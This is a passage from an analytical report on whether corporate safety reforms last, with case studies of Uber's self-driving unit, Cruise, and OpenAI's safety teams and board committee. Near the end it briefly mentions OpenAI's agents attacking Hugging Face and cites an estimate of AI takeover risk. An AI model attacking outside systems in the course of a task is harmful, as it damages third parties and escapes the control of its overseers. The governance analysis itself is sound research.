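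Uber had cameras pointed at its operators, but managers seldom checked the video unless someone had reported a problem. They still identified 18 operators who had broken the phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018, and dismissed nine of them. They probably missed many more because they checked so rarely. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed video of the operator in the Tempe crash, who had completed the same route 73 times in self-driving mode. In late 2017 Uber had rewarded her performance, which it judged on professionalism, collaboration and initiative.

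### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash. It closed the Arizona programme in May 2018 and let almost 300 workers go, according to Transport Topics' *Uber Expands Self-Driving Safety Report After NTSB Slams Culture*. Uber resumed self-driving tests in Pittsburgh on 20 December 2018, with most of the changes in place.

| Type | Change | Date |
|---|---|---|
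| Technical | Software allows for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk | By September 2018 |
| Technical | The Volvo's own warning and braking systems stay on | December 2018 |
| Technical | The system no longer delays emergency braking, and brakes even if it can only soften a crash | By December 2018 |
| Organisational | Uber publishes a safety report | November 2018 |
| Organisational | A second operator returns, and a camera monitors the driver's attention | December 2018 |
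| Organisational | A new safety department takes over operator training and operational safety | By December 2018 |
| Organisational | Work begins on an SMS | By May 2019 |
| Organisational | Uber publishes a safety case framework | 2019 |
| Organisational | Uber forms an independent safety review board | By late 2019 |
| Organisational | Uber expands its safety report | August 2020 |

The technical fixes addressed this crash well. In Uber's simulation of it, the September 2018 software recognised Herzberg from 88 metres away and started braking more than four seconds before the impact. But Uber ran the test itself, on a crash whose details it already knew, so the result is weak evidence of how the software would have handled a different mistake.

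Some of the organisational changes altered what Uber did in practice. The camera now sounded a chime when an operator looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor, so monitoring no longer depended on a manager deciding to check. Uber already had a drug-testing policy but had applied it only sporadically, and had not tested the operator even after the crash. It later gave the NTSB documents showing regular tests. Any employee could also report a safety concern and ask for testing to stop, though this was weaker than the power to stop it themselves.

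The SMS was further from completion. Uber hired someone with aviation safety experience to lead the work and told the NTSB in May 2019 that full implementation would take four to five years. In its November 2019 report, the NTSB said the plan and the new oversight of operators had only begun to address the unit's problems. Uber described its progress more favorably. FreightWaves' *Uber AV crash spotlights federal inaction on safety* reported that the company had implemented an aviation-style system, and The Nation Thailand listed the system and the review board among the fixes Uber said it had made.

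These reforms had faced little commercial pressure by then. When the NTSB published its report, the unit was testing only on a one-mile loop near its Pittsburgh headquarters, at no more than 25 mph. Before the crash it had kept 40 cars in Tempe alone and tested at up to 45 mph. Keeping two people in each car is fairly easy on a one-mile loop. Uber had removed the second operator in 2017 because it wanted many more cars on the road, so a better test of the reform would have been whether it kept the second operator when it wanted to expand again.

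### What Aurora kept

Aurora completed the purchase in January 2021. The clearest link between the two companies' safety work is Nat Beuse, a former federal road-safety official who led the safety team at Uber's unit and then took charge of safety at Aurora. Axios' *Aurora offers an open book test for self-driving cars* (2021) described Beuse as instrumental in creating the unit's new approach after the crash. Aurora made him its chief safety officer in April 2023.

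Beuse (2022), in *Testimony of Nat Beuse*, told Congress that Aurora was building an SMS. Aurora's chief executive was accountable for the safety of operations, a review board made risk decisions, and all employees could report concerns. This resembles what Uber had been setting up, but Beuse called it Aurora's own system and did not describe it as a continuation of Uber's. Aurora may have inherited Uber's ideas and some of its people rather than a working system.

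Aurora also published a safety case framework in August 2021. A safety case is a structured argument that a vehicle is safe enough to operate, with evidence for each claim. Aurora's framework divides the claim that its self-driving system is acceptably safe on public roads into five parts, such as whether the system drives proficiently and whether it copes safely with faults. Aurora (2022) pledged not to launch its self-driving trucks until the safety case for the first driverless operations was complete. This pledge is easier to check than a general commitment to safety. But Aurora decides when its own case is complete, and Beuse told Congress that the company supported letting manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

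Aurora's Safety Advisory Board consists of outside experts, including a former head of the federal road-safety agency and a former chief pilot at Boeing. It is unclear whether Aurora carried over any of Uber's own board. Beuse said the Aurora board offers an outside perspective and feedback but does not approve launches.

Aurora's *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025) still has sections on both the SMS and the advisory board, so the buyer had structures of the kind Uber promised more than four years after the sale. This is good evidence that they survived in name, but much weaker evidence that they kept any influence, because there is no public account of either one delaying a launch or changing a decision.

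Uber's own testing programme ended with the sale, and so did the rules written for it. In early 2022, though, Aurora had two people, a trained operator and a co-pilot, in the cabs of trucks hauling FedEx loads between Dallas and Houston. A rule requiring two people has no purpose once a truck runs with nobody aboard, so dropping it then would not count as decay. The company would instead have to justify, in its safety case, removing the people who used to catch the system's mistakes.

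Aurora's purchase could resemble the drug-plant acquisitions that Anand and colleagues linked to a halt in decay, since Aurora valued the safety work enough to put the unit's safety chief in charge of safety at Aurora. But inspectors could return to the drug plants, which kept operating under their new owners, while nobody could inspect Uber's unit after Aurora had absorbed it.

### How the NTSB closed its recommendation

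In December 2019, NTSB (2019) sent the head of Uber's unit a single recommendation, to finish implementing the SMS. The board almost certainly closed it between February and June 2021, just after Aurora bought the unit. NTSB (2021) listed the recommendation as open, with an acceptable response, on 1 February, and on 17 June Aurora (2021) published an interview with the NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, about the recommendation's recent closure. NTSB (2023) then left it off a list of recommendations that still required action. NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* dates the closure to 26 April 2024, which may be a mistake or refer to a later administrative step.

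By April 2024 the unit had ceased to exist more than three years earlier, so the later date would wrongly suggest that the NTSB was still following its progress six years after the crash.

The NTSB closed the recommendation with the rating "Exceeds Recommended Action", which it had given to only five other highway recommendations since 2010. Sumwalt said the unit had worked openly with regulators to learn from its mistakes. He said much of this work had been "standing up an SMS" and promoting such systems to the rest of the industry.

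This is a favourable judgement from an agency that had criticised the unit severely. But in May 2019 Uber had not expected to finish the SMS until 2023 or 2024, and the NTSB closed the recommendation about two years before 2023. The unit may have worked faster than it expected, but Sumwalt's wording suggests that the NTSB may have given credit for a system that was running but not yet mature. Some of the credit was for encouraging other companies, which doesn't show how well the unit managed its own risks.

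The recommendation's closure is reasonable evidence that the unit had built at least the main parts of what the NTSB asked for, but it doesn't show that those parts survived the move to Aurora. The NTSB had asked the unit to complete an SMS, not to maintain one for any length of time, and after closing the recommendation it no longer listed it as needing action.

### The recommendations to governments

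The NTSB wanted other developers to make similar changes without waiting for a death. "You do not have to have the crash first," Sumwalt told them at the board's hearing, as Transport Topics reported. The NTSB asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) to require a safety self-assessment from anyone testing a self-driving system on public roads, and to evaluate those assessments. Uber had published its reports voluntarily. NHTSA did not evaluate such reports, and the NTSB found that many contained little useful safety information.

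NHTSA (2020) replied that it would revisit the recommendations when there was more understanding and consensus about how to test these systems. It asked the NTSB to classify this response as acceptable, but the NTSB rated it unacceptable and had not changed that rating by March 2023.

In January 2025 NHTSA proposed a voluntary review programme for automated vehicles (*ADS-Equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program*, 2025). Even if finalised, it would not provide the compulsory assessment the NTSB wanted. By March 2026 NHTSA had finalised only one rule related to automated vehicle technologies and was using investigations and recalls to deal with safety problems, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). NHTSA also requires companies to report certain crashes after they happen, but the NTSB had wanted a check before testing began.

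Arizona acted quickly against Uber but did little about other companies. Its governor suspended the unit's self-driving tests eight days after the crash, and in October 2018 called for a new institute to research automated vehicles and advise on policy. The state did not create a process for reviewing developers' safety plans before they tested with a person in the car, as Uber had. In December 2019, the NTSB recommended both such a process and a group of experts to evaluate the applications, and asked for a reply within 90 days. In March 2023, it still listed both recommendations as awaiting a response. A later NTSB list gives closure dates for some recommendations, but none for those to Arizona or NHTSA.

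In December 2020, the NTSB closed one other recommendation from the Tempe crash. The recommendation asked an association of state motor vehicle agencies to tell its members about the crash and encourage them to review applications for testing. The association could do that without requiring anything of developers.

A federal rule requires airlines to manage safety risks, but the NTSB found no such requirement for companies testing automated vehicles on public roads. After Uber sold its self-driving unit to Aurora, keeping the reforms was therefore largely Aurora's choice.

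## Cruise: reforms that ended when General Motors stopped paying

Uber sold its self-driving unit, and some of the unit's safety work may have survived the sale. General Motors (GM) instead closed the robotaxi business of its subsidiary Cruise. A crash in San Francisco in October 2023 had led Cruise to replace its leaders and hire a safety chief. Cruise later agreed to three years of oversight by federal prosecutors. Less than a month after that agreement, in December 2024, GM announced the closure.

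### The crash in San Francisco

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a woman crossed a street in central San Francisco against a red light. A Nissan hit her, and its driver fled. The impact threw her in front of a driverless Cruise car, which hit her at about 18.6 mph, stopped briefly and then pulled forward about 20 feet with her trapped underneath. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise hired Exponent, an engineering consultancy, to find the technical cause, and the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine how Cruise had dealt with regulators. Cruise (2024) published both sets of findings. Exponent concluded that the car might not have been able to avoid the woman, and that a human driver would probably have hit her too.

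The dragging was a failure of Cruise's software. Just before the impact, the car's laser sensors detected only the woman's raised leg, so the system placed her beside the car and recorded a side collision. The car was programmed to make an emergency stop after a frontal collision but to pull over after a side collision. It was already in the outermost lane, where it was supposed to stop, but an error in its map kept the system from recognizing this. The car stopped because its wheels were turning at different speeds, which the system treated as a fault. According to Luu, who published notes on the investigation, it could otherwise have moved as far as 100 feet. Exponent thought an attentive human driver would have known that the car had hit something and would have stopped to check.

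### What Cruise told its regulators

At 3:45 the next morning, a Cruise engineer told colleagues that the car had moved after the collision. More than 100 employees learned of the dragging before Cruise briefed officials that day. Notes from a meeting to prepare for the NHTSA briefing described the dragging as "the biggest issue".

Cruise briefed the mayor's office, NHTSA and the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which had issued Cruise's driverless permit. In all three meetings, Cruise's staff tried to play a 45-second video that showed the dragging, but never mentioned the dragging, expecting officials to ask about it. The employee showing the video had a poor internet connection, so the officials probably didn't see it clearly, and nobody asked. At a fourth meeting, with the city's transport, police and fire departments, the video played properly and officials asked about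 the dragging.

Cruise left the dragging out of two written reports to NHTSA, an omission that a bad connection can't explain. A federal order required the company to describe the crash and its aftermath within a day, and to send an update on the tenth day. Cruise had left most of this work to a paralegal, and nobody told the paralegal to include the dragging. NHTSA did receive the full video about an hour before the first report. But Cruise did not describe the dragging in a report to NHTSA until early November, after the DMV had suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October.

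Quinn Emanuel reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 people. It blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but found that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead them. It also found some evidence that two senior employees were relieved when the DMV failed to notice the dragging. Luu thought much of the conduct the firm criticised was normal at technology companies, and probably more open than at most large ones.

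Ten months later, Cruise admitted to a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. The admission makes Quinn Emanuel's conclusion look generous, but it doesn't prove the firm wrong, because companies can settle a case for reasons other than guilt.

### What the investigation left out

Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, pointed out that Quinn Emanuel represented both GM and Cruise. The firm described Cruise's internal discussions at length but none of GM's, even though it found that Cruise had disclosed the dragging to NHTSA in November "at the urging of GM". Smith also criticised Cruise for redacting much of Exponent's analysis, including the number of cameras on the car. He objected to talk of "restoring" trust, arguing that the better question was what Cruise had to do to earn it.

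The investigation also lost witnesses because of Cruise's layoffs. Soon after the crash, two remote operators had told Cruise that they saw the car hit the woman or start to pull over, and one recalled being able to "see and hear the bumps". Quinn Emanuel learned of them only after Cruise had dismissed nearly a quarter of its staff. One declined an interview and the other did not reply.

A larger gap was that both firms listed Cruise's overall approach to safety as outside their scope, so neither asked whether Cruise had put too many cars on the road too soon. Former employees who spoke to Jessica Mathews (2024) for Fortune disagreed about this. One thought the cars were not ready, while another said Cruise had tested them thoroughly before it began charging for rides. A third claimed that the chief executive, Kyle Vogt, was making deployment decisions "on the fly at night" in 2023.

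Quinn Emanuel's recommendations therefore dealt mainly with crises and regulators. The firm wanted a dedicated regulatory team, regular training and a smaller crisis team. It also wanted a lawyer and either a safety chief or a senior engineer to approve every crash report, which would have directly addressed the failure in October. Quinn Emanuel also recommended revising Cruise's incident response procedure. Cruise already had a playbook for major incidents, but at least one employee said staff had abandoned it that night because it was "too manually intensive". Staff could abandon a new version for the same reason.

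### What Cruise changed

Cruise made most of its changes within five months of the crash, then began a slow return to the road.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October–November 2023 | Cruise takes its driverless cars off US public roads, then its cars with human drivers |
| November 2023 | It recalls the software in 950 vehicles |
| November 2023 | GM's head of legal affairs, Craig Glidden, becomes Cruise's chief administrative officer, and Vogt resigns |
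| December 2023 | Much of the senior leadership leaves, and Cruise cuts 24 per cent of its staff |
| February 2024 | Steve Kenner becomes chief safety officer |
| May 2024 | Cruise announces self-driving tests in Phoenix with human drivers aboard |
| August 2024 | It files another recall, for unexpected braking |
| By October 2024 | It is testing with human drivers in Texas and Arizona, and has resumed development work on California roads |

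By January 2024, 11 people involved directly or indirectly in briefing regulators had left Cruise. Removing them may have been necessary, but it could not guarantee that their successors would behave differently once the company was growing again.

The November recall changed how the software responded after a collision. Fortune (2023) reported that Cruise estimated a similar crash with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles without the update. Cruise's cars had driven just over five million miles in total when the crash happened. A few months of road tests could not have confirmed that the update reduced such a rare risk, so Cruise would have had to rely mainly on simulation.

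Kenner had more power than many safety chiefs. Mathews reported that Kenner could veto every step of the return, even a plan to put manually driven cars on the street. Kenner, who had previously worked at Uber and Aurora, according to Cruise, also took charge of the company's existing safety management system (SMS). GM had cited the system in its annual report for 2022, when it promised that safety would determine how fast Cruise expanded. The veto was the more important change, but there is no public account of Kenner using it.

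According to Axios' *GM grabs the wheel at Cruise amid self-driving taxi doubts* (2023), Kenner reported to Glidden, who kept his job at GM. Glidden also represented Cruise in the regulators' inquiries. GM had let Cruise run its own daily affairs before the crash, but afterward GM's head of product safety, Regina Carto, joined all of Kenner's meetings with NHTSA. GM's closer control probably made it easier to impose reforms on Cruise. It also left Kenner, the safety chief, with little protection if GM changed its mind.

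By May 2024, GM had cut Cruise's annual budget by $1 billion. The cut showed that GM was already less willing to pay for the business. It is not evidence that GM was underfunding the safety team, because a company with few cars on the road needs less money.

### The consent order and the deferred charge

Two federal agreements turned some of Cruise's promises into legal duties. Under NHTSA's *Consent Order*, signed on 26 September 2024, Cruise had to pay $1.5 million and accept at least two years of extra supervision, which NHTSA could extend by a year. Within 60 days it had to submit a plan for filing better crash reports. Every 90 days it had to report on:

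- how many vehicles it had operated in each zip code, how far they had driven and whether they had human drivers
- important changes to its driving software
- traffic violations by its self-driving cars
- its performance against its own safety benchmarks, including any that would require it to reduce operations

Cruise also had to meet with NHTSA every 90 days, with GM taking part. The benchmarks were potentially the most useful of these requirements, because NHTSA could have used them to check whether Cruise kept expanding after its own figures showed that it should cut back.

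After its incomplete reports on the October crash, Cruise reviewed its earlier crash reports and found four others that lacked necessary details about its self-driving system or the incident. All four concerned low-speed crashes without severe injuries.

In November 2024, Cruise signed a deferred prosecution agreement over the false record. It agreed to pay a $500,000 fine, run a safety compliance programme for three years and report on it annually, according to the Justice Department's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. Prosecutors could pursue the charge if Cruise broke the terms. They credited the company for publishing the investigation's findings and for no longer employing the people it held responsible.

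The announced terms did not include an independent monitor. GM had received one under a three-year deferred prosecution agreement in 2015 (Justice Department, *United States v. General Motors*). A monitor might have given a fuller account of whether Cruise's reforms worked, but would have had no authority over whether GM kept funding the company.

The fines were small for a company of GM's size. The two federal penalties and a $112,500 settlement that Cruise proposed to California's utilities regulator totalled about $2.1 million, roughly 0.2 per cent of the amount GM had cut from Cruise's annual budget. The DMV's suspension did far more damage, because it stopped Cruise's driverless service in its main market.

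### GM ends the funding

On 10 December 2024, GM (2024) announced that it would stop funding robotaxis. It cited an increasingly competitive market and the time and money needed to expand the business, and expected to save more than $1 billion a year. It planned to combine Cruise's technical staff with its own to work on self-driving features for personal cars.

GM did not mention the crash, but it had worsened both problems GM cited. Cruise spent months off the road while its rival Waymo kept operating, and its more careful return would have delayed any profit further. This doesn't show that GM closed Cruise to escape the reforms, since GM had invested more than $10 billion by then and could have reached the same decision without a crash.

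Hope (2025) reported in *Cruise Jobs Lost as General Motors Takes Complete Control* that GM completed its takeover of Cruise in February 2025. Cruise cut about half of its nearly 2,300 employees. NBC New York reported that Kenner was leaving that week, along with the chief executive and the head of government affairs. Kenner had been in his post for about a year.

The takeover did not cancel the consent order, which also binds Cruise's parents and successors. But the order did not require anyone to keep Kenner's post or his team, and most of the reports it required were about cars on the road, so there was little left to report once Cruise stopped running them. The order's basic two-year term ended in September 2026, and it is unclear whether NHTSA extended it. The DPA's three-year term runs until November 2027, though it is also unclear what a safety compliance programme now covers at a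 company without robotaxis.

Some of what Cruise learned may survive at GM. Carto and Kenner talked almost every day in the spring of 2024, so at least one senior GM safety official knew the work well. GM's existing driver-assistance system, Super Cruise, makes a failure like the one in San Francisco less likely, because drivers must watch the road and can stop the car if it hits someone.

That safeguard will weaken if GM starts selling a car in 2028 that lets drivers look away from the road, as it announced in October 2025. Software may then again have to control the car in the first seconds after a collision. GM could show that it still applies the lesson by publishing how the new system detects a person under the car and how it tested that detection.

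### The federal crash-reporting order

GM still has to report certain crashes, because the federal order that Cruise's reports failed to satisfy also covers driver-assistance systems. NHTSA issued the order in 2021 and used such reports to help investigate sudden braking by Cruise's cars. It found that the cars had contributed to ten reported crashes, four of which injured pedestrians, cyclists or other vulnerable road users. Cruise filed a recall for the sudden braking in August 2024.

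NHTSA loosened the order, effective June 2025. Companies now have five days to report a serious crash, instead of one, and no longer have to file an update on the tenth day. They do not have to report minor crashes of self-driving cars that cause less than about $1,000 of damage. A crash involving driver assistance no longer requires a report just because a vehicle was towed.

A crash like the one in San Francisco would still require a report, because it injured a pedestrian. The extra time may help companies file more accurate first reports, but lack of time was not Cruise's main problem. Its staff knew about the dragging almost 11 hours before they filed the first report, but they left it out then and again eight days later. Under the new deadline, Cruise could have waited to file until 7 October, the day after Forbes reported that its car had dragged the woman.

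### How to score a reform when the company closes

Kenner's post lasted about a year, but there is no public sign that GM weakened his veto before it ended the robotaxi business, so it would be misleading to count the post as a reform that decayed. Calling it a success would be just as doubtful, since nobody knows how it would have fared if Cruise had stayed open.

One way to handle this is to calculate a range. Suppose researchers follow ten reforms for three years. Two end when their companies close after the first year, four decay during the second year, and four last all three years. Counting the closures as decay gives a three-year survival rate of 40 per cent, and counting them as survivals gives 60 per cent. The Kaplan–Meier method removes those two reforms from the count after the first year, which leaves four survivors out of eight, or 50 per cent.

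The middle figure assumes that the closed companies' reforms would have fared like the others. That is doubtful for Cruise, because General Motors was looking to save $1 billion and might also have cut safety staff if it had kept the business open. The range is less precise, but it shows how much the estimate depends on what would have happened to the closed companies' reforms.

A closure can also remove the danger that a reform was meant to control. When GM ended Cruise's robotaxi work, pedestrians no longer faced any risk from those cars. Aurora, by contrast, kept testing self-driving vehicles after it bought Uber's unit, so people on the road still needed protection. It therefore helps to record both how many months a reform lasted and how much risky activity it covered. Cruise's reforms covered very little, because GM closed the business before it had resumed paid driverless rides, the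 step at which Kenner's veto would have mattered most.

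## OpenAI's safety bodies from the 2023 board crisis to mid-2026

Cruise closed before anyone could see whether its reforms would hold once it started growing again. OpenAI has grown quickly throughout this period while creating, merging and closing several safety teams. Most of those teams were not responses to an incident, so their closure is weak evidence about how long reforms last. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC), a board committee that can delay the release of a model, is closer to the reforms at Boeing and Uber, and it was still operating in autumn 2026.

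### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

In 2023 a nonprofit controlled OpenAI's for-profit business. On 17 November that year the nonprofit's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, many of them for Microsoft, its largest investor. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him gave up their seats. The fourth, Adam D'Angelo, who runs Quora, is the only director from that board who still has a seat, according to Inside Philanthropy.

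It is debatable whether the board crisis was a safety incident. A law firm that reviewed the events for the new board concluded in March 2024 that the directors had lost trust in Altman and that worries about product safety had not led to his dismissal. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said two months later that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes. These accounts are compatible, because a board that can't rely on what it hears about safety has a safety problem even if no product has failed.

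The new board mostly changed how OpenAI was governed, not how it tested or released models. It adopted new governance guidelines and a stricter conflict-of-interest policy, opened a whistleblower hotline and added board committees. The crisis may have mattered more than any of these changes. The directors had the formal power to dismiss the chief executive at any time, but when they did, pressure from staff and investors reversed the decision within a week. Later directors would have known this when they considered opposing him.

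The dispute over OpenAI's mission reached a jury in spring 2026, in a lawsuit by co-founder Elon Musk. Piedmont Exedra reported that Rosie Campbell, a former safety employee, and a director who had voted to dismiss Altman suggested in testimony that OpenAI was not properly fulfilling its mission.

### Five bodies and what became of them

OpenAI set up two of its best-known safety teams before the crisis. Superalignment, which began in July 2023, studied how people could control AI much more capable than themselves. Preparedness began in October 2023 to assess whether OpenAI's models could cause a catastrophe. OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework on 18 December 2023, a month after Altman's dismissal, but had announced the work in October, so the crisis had little to do with it. That version assigned the Preparedness team to evaluate models, forecast risks and report regularly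 to an internal Safety Advisory Group.

OpenAI created two later teams, AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment, in ordinary reorganisations. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI defines roughly as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Mission Alignment was meant to keep the company's work in line with its stated mission.

Of OpenAI's safety bodies, the SSC seems the most likely to have been created in response to an incident. The board created it in May 2024, less than two weeks after both leaders of the Superalignment team resigned and OpenAI dissolved the team. OpenAI did not say the committee was a response to the resignations, so this interpretation is based on the timing.

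The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) counted Superalignment, AGI Readiness and Preparedness as three safety structures OpenAI had dismantled. OpenAI denies having disbanded Preparedness.

| Body | Start | End | Stated purpose | What happened to its work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | July 2023 | May 2024 | Solve within four years how to control AI much smarter than people, with 20% of the computing power OpenAI had then secured | OpenAI spread it among other research teams |
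| Preparedness | October 2023 | Disputed (July 2026) | Assess catastrophic risks from models and plan safeguards | Separate leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement report to the head of safety |
| AGI Readiness | By 2024 | October 2024 | Advise on whether OpenAI and the world were ready for AGI | OpenAI divided it among other teams |
| SSC | May 2024 | Still operating | Oversee safety and security decisions | It moved from advising the board to overseeing releases |
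| Mission Alignment | September 2024 | February 2026 | Keep the company's work in line with its mission, and explain that mission | Members moved to other teams, and the leader became "chief futurist" and later left |

OpenAI's promise to its Superalignment team was unusual because it specified an amount. The company promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, for use over four years. The promise did not cover computing power secured later, so if OpenAI's capacity grew tenfold, the promised amount would be only 2 per cent of the new total.

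The team seems not to have received even that. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the team, that it never got the promised share of computing power. Jan Leike, one of its leaders, wrote when he resigned that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". A departing leader and anonymous sources are not neutral, but their accounts agree, and OpenAI could settle this by publishing how much computing power the team used. If they are right, OpenAI never provided the promised share, rather than providing it and later cutting it.

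OpenAI said it closed Superalignment to integrate the team's work more deeply into its research. It described the end of Mission Alignment as a routine reorganisation. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company merged safety and research under a new vice-president in July 2026, as its head of safety left.

Safety researchers who work beside the people training a model may see problems earlier and get them fixed more easily. They may also find it harder to object, because they share a manager and a deadline with the people they are checking. Boeing separated its delegated engineers from the design teams for this reason. An outsider can't tell which effect is stronger at OpenAI without knowing how many people and how much computing power each kind of safety work had before and after each reorganisation.

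### How the SSC gained its power

The Safety and Security Committee began as an advisory body. Alger (2024), in *OpenAI Board establishes Safety and Security Committee*, reported that it had 90 days to assess OpenAI's safeguards and would then make recommendations to the full board. Altman, the chief executive, was one of its four directors, so he was helping to review his own company's safety work. John Bambenek, a security consultant quoted by Alger, complained that he could see no outside involvement and warned of an echo chamber. He overstated the problem by describing the group as entirely employees or executives, since the five technical experts worked for OpenAI but the three directors other than Altman did not.

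In September 2024, at the end of the review, the board turned the SSC into an independent oversight committee. Altman left the committee, and Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon machine learning professor who had joined the board the previous month, became its chair. Company leaders now had to brief the committee on safety evaluations before major releases, and the committee, along with the full board, could delay a release until OpenAI had dealt with its concerns.

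This was a larger change than the one in May. The committee could now hold back a release, and the member with the strongest reason to oppose a delay had left. But the board had granted this power and could take it back.

### The agreements with two attorneys general

OpenAI gave up some of that freedom in October 2025, when it turned its for-profit business into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must consider a stated public purpose as well as profit. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of it. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in their states, could have gone to court to stop the change but agreed not to object in return for commitments from OpenAI. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains the commitments made to California, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings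 completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) summarises those made to Delaware.

Several of the commitments concern the SSC:

- It remains a committee of the nonprofit's board and oversees safety and security throughout the company.
- It can require the company to reduce a risk, including by halting the release of a model.
- Its chair may not sit on the company's board but can observe that board's meetings.
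- Within a year, at least one more of the nonprofit's directors must also stay off the company's board.
- The company must give the nonprofit the staff and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge.

On safety and security matters, the company's directors must also consider only OpenAI's mission and ignore shareholders' financial interests. The company must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year.

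These terms make the SSC harder to weaken quietly, because doing so would break a commitment to two state governments. Not For Private Gain, a campaign that had opposed the restructuring, counted 20 concessions in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). It called the result a substantial improvement on OpenAI's original proposal, but still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission.

Others doubted that the nonprofit would use its powers. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called its control "illusory," saying there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025).

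### Two requests for delay

Kolter testified in Musk's lawsuit in May 2026. According to the transcript quoted in Not For Private Gain (2026), he said that the SSC had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay models. On many other occasions, he said, it had held up a release by asking for more information before its final review. He said that the company had not pushed back.

This is better evidence than we have for most reforms at other companies, including the safety chief's veto at Cruise. Kolter was also testifying under oath, and even the campaign's lawyers rated OpenAI compliant with the commitment that lets the SSC halt releases.

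But Kolter was describing his own committee's work, and the public does not know which models he meant, how long the delays lasted or what they cost. The lack of resistance could mean that OpenAI's managers respect the committee, or equally that it asked only for delays they were willing to accept. A delay imposed over Altman's opposition shortly before an important launch would be a much harder test of the committee's power.

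It is also unclear how much that power covers. The agreements apply to decisions about "safety and security", but OpenAI has not published the contract that gives the SSC its approval right or explained how it interprets the phrase. The committee might, for example, be able to stop the public release of a model but have no say in how OpenAI tests it beforehand. The company plans to sell shares to the public in 2027 or sooner, and Not For Private Gain has asked it to confirm that the SSC's rights will survive the sale.

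### Overlapping boards and missing staff

In September 2026 Not For Private Gain set out three weaknesses in the nonprofit's oversight. OpenAI has since dealt with one of them.

The first was the overlap between the boards. Nine of the nonprofit's ten directors, all except Kolter, also sat on the company's board. Six of the ten had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. D'Angelo, who serves on the SSC, runs a company whose chatbot platform is a major OpenAI customer. The two directors who joined in July 2026, David Vélez and Robin Vince, lead financial companies that also buy from OpenAI.

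The agreements allow most of this. They let directors serve on both boards as long as they take annual training on their duties to each, and they let the company's board decide whether an outside interest compromises a director's independence. OpenAI can therefore say it is following the terms. But the same people have to supervise the company for the nonprofit and run it for the shareholders, and only safety and security decisions are exempt from the shareholders' interests.

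OpenAI had also not yet appointed the second director who would serve only on the nonprofit's board, which it had to do by late October 2026. It met that deadline. On 9 September, Paul Christiano announced that he was joining the nonprofit's board and the SSC. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on keeping advanced AI in line with human interests. The OpenAI Foundation said he would be a non-voting observer on the company's board, which fits the attorneys general's condition. It linked the appointment to the commitments of October 2025 and said governance was stronger with people "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions".

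Christiano has been willing to disagree in public. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that neither the AI industry nor OpenAI was on track to bring the risk of losing control of AI down to an acceptable level. He added that outsiders should judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". In November he put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year at about 10 per cent and said AI companies should stop their work on algorithms "right now" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*).

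His arrival changes the full board only slightly but matters more on the SSC. If nobody else has joined or left, nine of the full board's eleven directors still sit on both boards. The SSC had four members after the 2024 changes. If those four remain, two of its five members now have no seat on the company's board.

The third weakness was a lack of staff, and there is no public sign that this has changed. The nonprofit made its first full-time hires in March 2026, almost five months after the restructuring, and announced that they would work on grantmaking and general operations. By September it had no chief executive and no known employee whose job was to support the SSC. The committee's members are part-time directors, who now also have to oversee OpenAI's investigation into how its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026.

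OpenAI's position seems to be that safety staff belong in the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, was asked at the trial whether the nonprofit had employees working on AI safety research. He said the company does the research and "ensures safety", while the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization". The SSC can demand reports from the company's leaders, but it depends on the people it oversees to prepare them, much as NASA's headquarters safety office depended on analysis from the Shuttle programme. With a few analysts of its own, the committee could check safety evaluations itself.

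OpenAI could answer much of this criticism in its first annual report on the mission, which it had not published by September. OpenAI's agreement to supply the nonprofit with staff and services is also private, so the company may be providing help that outsiders cannot see.

Some former OpenAI employees still think the SSC is worth appealing to. In October 2026, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed addressed an open letter to the SSC and two other groups because, they wrote, those groups "hold oversight responsibility for safety at OpenAI" (Korbak, Wang and Balesni, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*).

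### The two frameworks

The SSC's work depends partly on the rules it can judge a release against. Since May 2026 OpenAI has had two sets of these rules, and its strictest promise appears only in the set that California's AI law does not clearly let the state enforce.

The older set is OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the April 2025 revision of a policy it first published in 2023. It tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the "High" level if it could significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm, and "Critical" if it could create a new kind of threat. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before it releases a High model. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

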